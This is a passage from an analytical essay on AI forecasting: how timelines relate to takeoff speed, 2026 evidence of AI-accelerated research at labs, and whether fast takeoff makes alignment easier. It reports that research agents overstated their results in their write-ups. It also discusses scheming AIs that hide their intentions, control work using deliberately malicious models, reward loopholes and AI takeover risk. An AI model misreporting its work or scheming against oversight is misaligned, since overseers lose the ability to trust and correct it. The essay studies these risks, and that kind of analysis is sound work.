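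When Kokotajlo's model came out, he expressed a similar doubt about its link between shorter timelines and faster takeoff. Part of him thinks that takeoff after a long wait should be *extremely* fast, because so much computing power would have accumulated and the first methods to cross the threshold would use it wastefully. Steven Byrnes's scenario of a late but sudden arrival also combines long timelines with fast takeoff.

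However, developers may use an overhang before human-level AI arrives. Davidson expected that if nobody could train such an AI by about 2035, there would be enough computing power to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best existing systems. Developers could use it to let those systems reason for longer or make many attempts at each problem. He thought this could bring human-level AI forward by about five years. The extra chips would then shorten timelines gradually instead of causing a jump later. The overhang argument is therefore most convincing if human-level AI depends on a missing idea that no amount of computing power can replace.

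Takeoff can be fast even if powerful AI arrives late and there is no overhang. METR's model, which has eight parameters compared with the AI Futures Model's 33, reaches more than 99% automation of AI research in late 2032. In most of its simulations, research output is still 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. The METR researcher who built it suspects that ordinary growth in computing power and automation will produce extremely powerful AI on medium timelines, even without the developments behind the AI Futures Model's fastest forecasts.

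### How the starting milestone changes the answer

Paul Christiano gave another reason to expect slow takeoff to go with *short* timelines. He argued in 2018 that before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful, slightly weaker AI will already be changing the economy. AI therefore starts to have large effects earlier in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

In Davidson's framework, if the difficulty of human-level AI stays the same, making takeoff two years shorter delays human-level AI by roughly three years. AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks would then arrive about five years later. Human-level AI is delayed because weaker systems become useful later and have less time to speed up research, so people have to do more of the work without them.

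This is consistent with Davidson's other result, that easier AI means both shorter timelines and faster takeoff. Someone mainly unsure how hard human-level AI is to build should expect short timelines and fast takeoff to go together. Someone confident about that difficulty, but unsure how useful weaker AI will be along the way, should expect short timelines to go with slow takeoff.

The sign can also depend on which milestone the timeline refers to. Here are two worlds with invented dates:

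| | Gradual world | Sudden world |
|---|---|---|
| **AI starts to have large economic effects** | 2028 | 2032 |
| **AI is far beyond human level** | 2038 | 2034 |
| **Length of takeoff** | 10 years | 2 years |

For the same two worlds, whether short timelines go with slow or fast takeoff depends on what "short timelines" means. The gradual world sees economic effects sooner, so short timelines go with slow takeoff if the term refers to those effects. They go with fast takeoff if it refers to superintelligence, which the sudden world reaches sooner.

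Part of this is just arithmetic. The end of takeoff comes at its start date plus its length, so

*covariance(end date, length) = covariance(start date, length) + variance(length)*

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be large together. Variance measures how much a single quantity varies and is never negative, so using the end date always pushes the result towards "short timelines go with fast takeoff". Even if the start date and the length were unrelated, forecasts of early superintelligence would tend to come with forecasts of fast takeoff. The AI Futures Model's 35% doesn't have this problem, because the superhuman coder comes before the period that *b* describes.

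How fast takeoff appears also depends on where the measurement starts. Davidson gave a 25% chance that AI would go from 20% to 100% of the economy's cognitive tasks in less than a year, but only a 10% chance that it would go from 20% to 100% of AI research that quickly. He expects AI to do more than 20% of AI research by the time it can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, so progress is already faster when the economy-wide measurement starts.

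The most useful milestone for planning safety work is probably full automation of AI research, with takeoff measured from that point. Reaching this milestone early may not be evidence of a stronger feedback loop afterwards, because computing power, data from other fields and the time that experiments take could all limit the loop without having delayed automation much.

### Evidence from 2026

The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls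 to 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would combine a very short timeline with a very fast takeoff. The main dispute is whether the acceleration will compound.

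Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updates strongly towards shorter timelines but only moderately towards progress that keeps accelerating after full automation. He divides the feedback loop into three steps: more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces still more capable AI.

METR's findings persuaded him that more capable AI adds much more labour than he had thought. This common cause would link timelines to takeoff, because the extra labour speeds up research both before and after full automation. He changed his mind less about how much the labour helps. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and that could become scarce. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled even though its training compute didn't grow any faster than before, so extra labour clearly helps even without extra chips. But a shortage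 of computing power could still cap research at several times today's pace, a limit Anthropic wouldn't have reached yet. In that case, full automation could come early but lead to only a limited acceleration.

Other bottlenecks could have the same effect. A July 2026 report in *The future of AI*, a collection by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that work that can't be done in parallel might hold up even millions of virtual researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines often think that even after AI research is automated, AI will struggle to become superhuman in other fields, where data is harder to collect, and METR's findings don't bear on that. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic had more computing power for experiments, in which case AI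 assistance may explain less of the acceleration than METR thought.

The acceleration could also be a one-off. A recent addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's progress made a similar jump only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was late to benefit from the same training method. If so, its faster progress would still favour shorter timelines, but there would be much less reason to expect another doubling.

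The AI Futures Project took METR's findings as evidence for both short timelines and a fast takeoff. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the findings implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. In the August version of the model, such a speed-up by November had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings. When they kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. After considering other evidence, the forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

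Selecting simulations in this way can't test whether timelines and takeoff are correlated, because it relies on a correlation already in the model. Simulations with a strong early speed-up also tend to have a fast takeoff, partly because of what the forecasters assumed about coding and taste. Keeping only those simulations therefore makes the predicted takeoff faster, even though METR observed only the period before full automation. The group said it had no firm explanation for why the August model was so far off, which is another reason to be careful with what the same model implies about takeoff.

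OpenAI's data also show an acceleration in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed how well 13 of the company's models predicted code they hadn't seen. The error measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

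If AI research assistants caused this jump, it is evidence for both earlier arrival and a strong feedback loop. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. If so, the jump brings arrival closer but doesn't suggest that progress will keep accelerating. It would also be a small example of the compute overhang that Altman described, since a delay led to a sudden catch-up.

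Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. AI needs those skills to automate research, so a sevenfold acceleration in pretraining doesn't mean that automation is approaching seven times as fast.

Tests of research taste inform forecasts of both timelines and takeoff. According to Halstead in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, on tasks whose results people can verify. Halstead took this as evidence that the Automated Coder would come sooner too. Partly because of P-Zero's work, Lifland raised his setting for how quickly AI's research taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3.

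That setting affects both the second stage of the AI Futures Model and *b*, so a higher value makes both earlier full automation and a faster takeoff more likely. Better taste also weakens the case for a computing bottleneck during takeoff, since AI that chooses better experiments needs fewer of them. But Lifland's change was small.

Halstead also gives a reason the Automated Coder might arrive later. He thinks it plausible that misalignment or poor judgement about what is true will delay it more than a lack of narrow technical skill will. In that case, the speed-up from AI assistance might grow more slowly than the recent trend implies.

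AI may also become very good at choosing experiments within a given task while remaining poor at inventing new approaches. If full automation requires the second skill, it will arrive later than P-Zero's results alone would suggest. Takeoff could be slow if AI's ability to invent new methods improves only gradually. But if invention is the last missing skill and AI acquires it quickly, its other research skills may by then be far beyond human level, and late automation would lead to a very fast takeoff.

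## Whether fast AI progress implies easier alignment research

A fast takeoff leaves less time for safety work, but it might also mean that alignment needs less of it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project suggested this in September 2025, in the comments on *The title is reasonable* (Raemon, 2025). He was responding to Greenblatt's rough estimate of whether AI could do enough alignment work in time, which assumed that the same amount of work would be needed at any takeoff speed. Lifland thought the amount would probably vary with takeoff speed.

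His argument has two premises:

1. If takeoff is fast, research effort pays off well, so a given amount of thinking produces a lot of progress in capabilities.
2. Alignment research resembles capabilities research, so effort tends to pay off well in both or in neither.

If both are true, alignment should tend to take less labour when takeoff is fast and more when it is slow. The worst combination, hard alignment with fast takeoff, would then be less likely than the product of their separate probabilities.

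Greenblatt mostly agreed and suggested a common cause. Researchers may be unable to learn much about large AI systems from small experiments and theory, with no easy way around this. Each advance in capabilities would then take a lot of labour, which would make takeoff slow, and alignment research would be hard for the same reason.

He also gave a counterexample, in which intelligence might have a small, simple core that someone could work out largely from first principles. Capabilities would then take little further labour, but Greenblatt thinks alignment would be harder. He later called machine learning a shallow subject compared with mathematics, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, and said he expects most progress to come from good intuitions about experiments rather than deep insights. That view counts somewhat against a simple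 core, but the history of the field wouldn't show one if nobody has found it yet.

### Fast takeoff without easy research

The first premise is true of some fast takeoffs but not all. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland describes the software feedback loop with two numbers. Both concern software efficiency, which is how much AI developers get out of the same chips:

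- *beta* is how many factors of ten the total stock of past research has to grow by to make software ten times as efficient.
- *M* is how many factors of ten research effort grows by when software becomes ten times as efficient, because the AI doing the research has better taste.

Progress keeps accelerating if *M* is greater than *beta*. That can happen because *beta* is low, which means research produces large gains, or because *M* is high, which means AI quickly becomes a better researcher.

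As a made-up example, suppose that *beta* is 0.5 and *M* is 0.6 in one world, while *beta* is 1 and *M* is 1.2 in another. Progress accelerates in both. But a tenfold gain in efficiency takes about three times as much accumulated research in the first world and ten times as much in the second, so research is unusually productive only in the first. In the second, the improved AI researchers may do a great deal of alignment work, but their skill is no reason to think that alignment requires less of it.

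Takeoff could also be fast because of a compute overhang, which again implies nothing about how productive research labour is. So learning that takeoff will be fast should make people expect productive research only to the extent that they think a low *beta* is the likely cause. There isn't much evidence on that. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that the debate about an intelligence explosion rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that new experiments are the best way to improve it.

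Where the premise holds, a fixed safety budget pays for little safety work per step in capabilities. Lifland argues that each step might also require less safety work, which would partly offset this.

### Alignment research that resembles capabilities research

Some alignment research already works much like capabilities research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small model with it, received scores on three to five tests and tried again. The agents could read each other's results and build on them.

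Scores rose steadily for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. In every case, the agents' top method also beat the original model on a separate test the agents had never seen. The best methods also outperformed ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven kinds for which the researchers submitted any. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours and no chance to revise, while each winning method was the best of roughly 150.

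The methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, which is the result most relevant to Lifland's argument. Greenblatt proposed that the common cause was whether small experiments generalise, and in this case they did. But these models had a few billion parameters, so a fivefold increase in size is a small step towards the systems people worry about.

Chen and colleagues also chose problems that suit this method, as they acknowledge. They contrast these failures with harder problems, such as getting an AI to reveal what it knows. Even for the failures they studied, the agents needed several different tests, because improvements from training against just one didn't carry over to others.

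*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that the hard-to-measure part of alignment matters most. Unlike capabilities researchers, who can check a benchmark score, alignment researchers can't put a powerful AI in a position to cause a catastrophe and see whether it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply about the powerful system.

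They also have to judge how strong the combined evidence is. Twenty reassuring experiments may provide little more evidence than one if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption, and AIs doing the research are especially likely to share mistakes if they had the same training. Later work exposes such errors in most sciences, but in alignment a company might deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices them. The argument holds even if the AIs aren't scheming, because human feedback trains them to produce work that looks right to people.

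If Bowkis and colleagues are right, a large part of alignment research could yield little even while capabilities research yields a lot, and the second premise would be false for that part.

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* attempts to compare the two kinds of research in numbers. Its author spent about a week scoring five areas of safety and five of capabilities on how readily AI could speed them up, then averaged the scores with ratings from AI models. On a scale of 1 to 10:

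| | Safety research | Capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| **Quality of feedback** | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| **Freedom from computing bottlenecks** | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| **Overall, with all seven factors weighted** | 5.2 | 6.5 |

The overall gap is smaller than the variation within each group. Tests for dangerous capabilities score 5.9 and alignment theory scores 4.0, while improving the algorithms used in pretraining scores 5.4. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that Lifland's premise may be true of only some alignment projects.

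The computing scores also cast doubt on the other half of his conclusion, that slow takeoff goes with harder alignment. Takeoff might be slow because capabilities researchers lack the chips to test their ideas. If safety research depends less on chips, labour could still be productive in that field, and slow takeoff would not be evidence that alignment is harder.

### The Shah–Greenblatt exchange on feedback

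Rohin Shah's argument that capabilities research will lose much of its advantage in feedback was a reply to one of Greenblatt's estimates. Greenblatt had given a 60% chance that AI companies would fail to make an AI fit to take over safety work, even if the AI wasn't scheming. He later called this estimate too pessimistic. Shah asked why the chance should be so high, since capabilities research would by then also need AI with good judgement on tasks that are hard to check. He argued that the main difference between the two fields was scheming, and Greenblatt's estimate already assumed there was none.

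Greenblatt replied that capabilities research would still have much better feedback than alignment research, and that a large society of AIs might drift over a long period in a way that left it good at improving AI but disastrous at alignment. Shah saw no reason to expect this rather than the reverse.

Greenblatt then argued that the risk doesn't depend on safety research being more fragile than capabilities research. Suppose there is a 10% chance that safety research goes badly wrong while capabilities research continues, and a 10% chance of the reverse. The first possibility still adds as much as ten percentage points to the risk of an AI takeover. The second doesn't cancel this, although it might give safety researchers more time. Shah answered that a 20% chance of exactly one going wrong was very high. He expected the two to succeed or fail together unless someone could point to an important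 structural difference. His view is very close to Lifland's second premise.

Greenblatt said the difference was that AIs that hide their scheming are hard to study, especially if they are three standard deviations more capable than the AI studying them. Shah accepted this, but thought studying them also had an advantage, because it probably wouldn't involve very long tasks, while capabilities research probably would.

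He also gave examples of work that doesn't need a real schemer. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, can learn a lot from ordinary models. Researchers who work on control, which aims to prevent harm even from a hostile AI, can practise on models that they have told or trained to be malicious. Shah thought that using AI to help people oversee other AI could also make substantial progress, though long tasks would probably be an obstacle there too. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research said it was unclear whether such progress would reduce the risk from scheming.

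Long tasks slow down testing for capabilities researchers. A commenter on *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* gives the example of an AI that does well at most week-long tasks. The obvious way to test whether a new version is better is to give it harder tasks, which takes a very long time. Researchers then have to speed up the test or find a quicker measure that tracks the same ability. The commenter makes exceptions for work on efficiency, where ability stays constant, and for pretraining, where prediction error is already a quick measure.

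There are already signs of this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the abilities AI needs for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

According to the same commenter, long tasks are less of a problem for alignment research because researchers already rely on short substitutes. They could never run the natural test, which would be to give an AI enough power to take over and watch what it does. But Bowkis and colleagues regard those substitutes as the source of the trouble. A short test quickly shows how the AI behaves in the test, but that may be poor evidence of whether it is aligned.

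### What AI needs to learn for a fast takeoff

Recent experiments support Shah's view that some AI research is hard to do well and hard to judge. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents spent six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing on the research questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents had some impressive ideas but abandoned them after testing them on poor data. When their own automated reviews found problems, they mostly added caveats.

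Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that humans had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and the agents' write-ups overstated their results, which suggests that relying on an AI's account of its own research is risky. Researchers could detect the overstatement by measuring performance, but alignment researchers have no comparable measure of whether a powerful AI can be trusted.

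What these results mean for Lifland's argument depends on whether takeoff can be fast without AI getting good at open-ended research. *AI as Normal Technology* doubts that it can. It predicts that AI will bring faster progress on narrow goals with clear measures, such as efficiency, but not an explosion. If this is right, takeoff would be fast only once AI could do research that is hard to score. Such an AI would probably also be useful for the less measurable parts of alignment, which would support Lifland's second premise.

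Greenblatt thinks measurable work could take AI much further. In the podcast, he explains that companies can train AI on many small, automatically scored research tasks, such as making a small model learn faster. Researchers can see when they are halfway to a goal, and separate improvements usually add up. He expects skills from these tasks to transfer fairly well to the rest of AI research, and his median forecast is that full automation would produce four or five years' worth of progress in one year. If takeoff is fast for these reasons, its speed is good evidence that work on measurable alignment failures will be productive, but weak evidence about other alignment work.

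The second premise therefore seems sound for problems like those Chen and colleagues studied, but doubtful for judging whether a much more capable system is safe. A modest positive correlation between fast takeoff and low requirements is plausible. The correlation would be strong only if most alignment work can be measured, or if takeoff depends on AI mastering work that can't be measured.

### How the correlation changes the chance of success

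Lifland also claimed that this correlation should make people's probabilities more extreme. An optimist should become more optimistic, and a pessimist more pessimistic.

A simple model shows why. Let *A* be the logarithm of the alignment work available before AI becomes dangerous, and *R* the logarithm of the work required. Alignment succeeds if *A* is greater than *R*. Logarithms to base 10 are convenient because both quantities could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which is then a difference of one unit. If *A* and *R* follow normal distributions, the chance of success is

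*P(success) = Φ(m ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_R² − 2ρσ_Aσ_R))*

Here *m* is the average margin, the mean of *A* minus the mean of *R*. The standard deviations σ_A and σ_R measure how uncertain *A* and *R* are, and *ρ* is the correlation between *A* and *R*. *Φ* gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Lifland's argument implies a positive *ρ*, because when takeoff is slow due to the labour each step takes, more alignment work is available but more is required. Greenblatt's simple core would lower *ρ*.

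With both standard deviations set to 1, the chances are:

| Average margin | *ρ* = −0.5 | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **+0.5 (typically three times the work required)** | 61% | 64% | 69% |
| **−0.5 (typically a third of the work required)** | 39% | 36% | 31% |

A positive correlation doesn't change the average margin, but it makes large departures from that average less likely. An optimist, whose average margin is positive, worries mainly about having little time and a hard problem at once, and the correlation makes that combination rarer. It also makes a slow takeoff with easy alignment rarer, which is a pessimist's main hope. If the average margin is zero, the chance of success is 50% whatever the correlation.

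The correlation also changes how much takeoff speed matters. The next table keeps the optimist's average margin of +0.5 and compares a takeoff that allows ten times the typical amount of alignment work with one that allows a tenth:

| | *ρ* = −0.5 | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff, ten times the typical work** | 99% | 93% | 88% |
| **Fast takeoff, a tenth of the typical work** | 12% | 31% | 50% |

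If difficulty is unrelated to takeoff speed, the slow takeoff only helps. With a correlation of +0.5, it is also evidence that research is less productive, so people should expect alignment to take about three times as much work as they thought, which cancels half of the gain on the logarithmic scale. The fast takeoff still removes nine-tenths of the available work, but it is also evidence that research is more productive, so people should expect alignment to take only about a third as much work as they thought. Slow takeoff therefore helps less, and fast takeoff hurts less, than if difficulty stayed the same. With a negative correlation, both effects are larger.

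If the correlation were perfect and the two uncertainties were equal, takeoff speed wouldn't matter, because the work required would always change by the same factor as the work available. A rough model that Lifland describes on AXRP comes close to assuming this. The chance of successful alignment in the model depends on how much computing power a company devotes to alignment, relative to what it would devote to capabilities at full speed, and on how well its leaders make decisions. If those stay the same, a faster takeoff doesn't lower that chance. Lifland considers the model very simple, but he thinks forecasters need a credible way to estimate how likely a given training process is to produce an aligned AI more than they need better equations. He thinks finding one will be very difficult.

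The correlation doesn't necessarily justify raising Greenblatt's original estimate, either. He gave perhaps an 80% chance of success after a good handover, using one figure for the work required. If the standard deviation of *A* is 1, that corresponds to an average margin of 0.84. Allowing for uncertainty about the requirement, also with a standard deviation of 1, lowers the chance to 72%. Adding a correlation of +0.5 brings it back to exactly 80%. The two changes together raise an optimist's estimate only if

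*σ_R < 2ρσ_A*

With a correlation of +0.25, for example, the requirement would have to be less than half as uncertain as the amount of work available. That seems unlikely, given how little anyone knows about the requirement.

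## How the kind of AI that arrives first could set all three

Lifland links takeoff speed to alignment difficulty through how much progress a unit of research brings. Both may also depend on what kind of AI developers are building. The kind of AI could affect timelines too, making it a common cause of all three, because some approaches already work well and others still lack a crucial idea.

If AI automates AI research in the next few years, it will probably be a language model. If that takes until the 2040s, people will have had much longer to find a different approach. So whether alignment is easier if AI arrives early depends partly on whether language models are easier to align than whatever might replace them.

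### Why language models might be easier to align

Forethought thinks developers can fairly easily train language models to act on human values, because the models gain a deep understanding of those values from human text. It expects this to be much harder with AI that has learnt from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft. Overall, Forethought still thinks an AI takeover is less likely on longer timelines.

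But a system can understand human values without acting on them, as con artists do. *Foom & Doom 2* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) describes a more direct way for language models to end up acting like people. When a certain word follows a passage in the pretraining data, the model becomes more likely to produce that word in similar places, so human behaviour in the data directly becomes the model's own behaviour. The model also picks up human habits and desires. Since people who write kindly are mostly not planning a betrayal, a model that learns from them probably isn't either.

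Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn the way brains do, points out that people don't learn like this. Someone who watches a stranger queue for ice cream learns what the queue is for, but joins it only if they want ice cream or want to fit in.

He estimates that about 99% of a language model's competence comes from imitation. He illustrates this with made-up chances of a model proving a difficult theorem: 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on feedback from people or other AIs, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In this example, pretraining supplies 47 of about 49.5 factors of ten of improvement, or 95%. That shows where the skill comes from, but it is weaker evidence about the model's goals, because a few words of new instructions can change what a skilled employee is working towards while nearly all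 their knowledge stays the same.

Byrnes himself expects later training to erode the advantage that language models get from imitation, and they could lose much of it on the way to superintelligence. In his account, pretraining produces a lot of behaviour that is lastingly kind, a little that is kind only until betrayal would benefit the model, and plenty that is grumpy or incoherent. Training on feedback removes most of the grumpiness and incoherence, but it can't separate lasting kindness from the temporary sort because they look the same during training. Reinforcement learning on hard tasks then rewards whatever succeeds, which he expects to favour ruthlessness.

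### Byrnes's argument for a different kind of AI

In June 2025, in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argued that superintelligence will come from something other than language models:

1. Language models will never carry out very large projects alone, such as founding a company and building it up to $1 billion a year in revenue. Byrnes states this as his belief and doesn't defend it.
2. Some other algorithm can do such things, because brains do. He thinks human intelligence comes mostly from a fairly uniform learning algorithm in the cortex, simple enough for a rather small genome to specify. Nobody has worked out what it is.
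3. AI that used this "simple(ish) core of intelligence" would need very little computing power. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system as well as run it.
4. Once such AI does anything impressive, another 0 to 30 person-years of research will make it superintelligent.
5. It will probably arrive 5 to 25 years from when he was writing, so between 2030 and 2050.
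6. Unless someone makes a conceptual breakthrough first, it will be badly misaligned.

The fourth step is the most unusual. Byrnes contrasts his figure with the millions of person-years that the *AI 2027* scenario assigns to the same gap. Language models became useful early because they could copy what people already knew. AI that has to work everything out for itself lacks that head start, so it looks unimpressive for a long time. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learnt board games by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, and going far beyond it took little more. He thinks anything that could keep brain-like AI from superintelligence would already have kept it from being useful at all.

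He estimates that the change from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent AI will take two years at most, and it might happen within a single training run. AI research would become fully automated during that period, so takeoff measured from that point would be even shorter. Such a fast takeoff wouldn't depend on AI improving itself, because each step would require very little work.

This kind of fast takeoff leaves the least room for safety research. If the takeoff requires 30 person-years of capabilities work and safety gets 5% of the labour, safety gets about 1.6 person-years. Even an equal split would provide only 30, whereas Greenblatt estimated that AIs would need to do 2 million person-years of work after a handover. Byrnes concludes that the alignment work has to happen while the new kind of AI still seems irrelevant. He thinks that by the time it could help with alignment, inventing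 superintelligence would be much easier for it.

Byrnes also expects alignment to be harder. Brain-like AI would get its goals from a reward function that developers write in code, and such functions tend to have loopholes. One program that learnt to play Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing. Observing people would teach the AI how they behave without giving it any reason to care about them. Most humans care about other people, but Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, and nobody knows how to write a reward function that has the same effect. The AI would also keep learning, so a test that found it unable to do something dangerous might soon be out of date.

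In this argument, learning without imitation therefore removes both the human-level plateau that might slow takeoff and the main source of kind behaviour. This is a more specific common cause of fast takeoff and difficult alignment than Greenblatt's remark that alignment would be harder if intelligence had a simple core. This kind of AI arrives late for a separate reason, which is that nobody has found the algorithm.

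### What this does to the combinations

Byrnes's view links hard alignment with fast takeoff, but it links both with *longer* timelines. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which language models have a 70% chance of automating AI research first:

| | If language models get there first (70%) | If a new kind gets there first (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of short timelines** | 70% | 10% |
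| **Chance of fast takeoff** | 40% | 90% |
| **Chance of hard alignment** | 30% | 80% |

To isolate the effect of the common cause, suppose the three are unrelated once the kind of AI is known. The combinations then have these probabilities, next to what they would be if the same overall chances were independent:

| | If independent | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard alignment and fast takeoff** | 25% | 30% |
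| **Hard alignment, fast takeoff and short timelines** | 13% | 8% |
| **Hard alignment, fast takeoff and long timelines** | 12% | 22% |

Hard alignment and fast takeoff come together more often, but the worst combination becomes less likely, because most of the added danger arrives late.

If the short timelines in this example don't come true, the chance that a new kind of AI arrives first rises from 30% to 56%, and the chance of hard alignment rises from 45% to 58%. The field would have had more years to prepare, but it should also expect a harder problem. Research on language models might be of limited use in solving it.

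### Would weaker versions come first?

A comment on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that takeoff would be slower than the post predicts, because people would have a worse version of the new AI before they had the complete version. They could combine this early version with language models or run it in enormous data centres to make up for its inefficiency. The commenter expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

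A simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress either. The commenter thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, yet getting them this far took many years of research. Programs also took years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. The commenter estimates that even AlphaZero needed perhaps 30 to 300 times as much computing power to reach strongly superhuman play as to reach the level of a skilled human.

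Byrnes asks what would hold progress back once a system was clearly on track. The commenter answers that the first version to match top experts might use a thousand times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, and that closing this efficiency gap would take a while. In a July 2026 addition to his essay, Byrnes replies that the long run of efficiency gains in language models, to the extent they are real, comes from the models' reliance on data and computing power, and that brain-like AI wouldn't share this.

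The brain's evolution gives the commenter some support. Evolution built the brain in small steps that mostly had to be useful at the time, so parts of the algorithm should be useful on their own. But people copying the finished design may add the parts in a different order, and the last one they find could be the one that all the others need. The figure of 0 to 30 person-years is right only if something like this happens. That is possible, but the only kind of general-purpose AI so far didn't develop that way.

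If the commenter is right, developers would get time to study weak versions of the hard-to-align AI, and hard alignment would be less strongly correlated with fast takeoff. Suppose that in the example above, the chance of fast takeoff with the new kind of AI is 50% instead of 90%. Hard alignment and fast takeoff then occur together 20% of the time, barely more than the 19% we would expect if they were independent. The correlation between hard alignment and late arrival doesn't change.

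### Could language models find the new approach?

Another reply to Byrnes is that language models will discover the new kind of AI themselves, which would make it part of the usual scenario in which AI speeds up AI research. Byrnes expects language models to help only in the way that search engines and programming libraries do. Even if they did discover it, he is more concerned with what happens afterwards.

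The correlation depends a lot, though, on who invents brain-like AI. If language models could invent it in the next few years, Byrnes's hard alignment and fast takeoff would no longer come late. In the example, raising the new kind's chance of short timelines from 10% to 50% raises the probability of the worst combination from 8% to 17%. The safety of language models would also be less reassuring, since an aligned language model might automate AI research and soon produce a successor that is much harder to align. But language models good enough to invent a new kind of AI could probably also do a lot of alignment research.

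Byrnes's example has since become evidence on this question. To answer the objection that someone would already have found a much better kind of AI if one were possible, he pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that nobody had proved despite a $1 million prize. He left open whether billions of dollars would have been enough to get a proof, and noted that proofs can be hard to find and still look elegant in hindsight.

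On 20 November 2026, seventeen months after his essay, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Byrnes is still right that a missing idea can hold up a famous problem for a very long time, as the Riemann hypothesis stayed open for 167 years. But its proof also shows how quickly AI can solve such a problem once it is good enough, and the AI was of the kind that he considers a dead end. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis,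 would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. This should lower confidence in forecasts of when anyone will find another missing idea, including Byrnes's 5 to 25 years.

The proof is inelegant so far. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and one number theorist said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Mathematicians may yet find a short version. But if the analogy with AI is worth anything, it now suggests that a sufficiently capable system can succeed by an extremely long route, without first finding a simple core.

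Claude also did more than a search engine would, though it didn't work alone. Torres summarises *Quanta* reporting that describes months of repeated work under expert guidance. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) adds that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting. It also credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. AI researchers working with a language model in a similar way might find a new learning algorithm well before language models could do it alone.

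People disagree about how far this kind of ability extends. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks the methods should work for anything that can definitely be tested, including making AI better at making AI. Williams thinks they may not generalise very far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. Epoch AI's test was closer to the skill in question, and agents fell far short of a recent human training technique.

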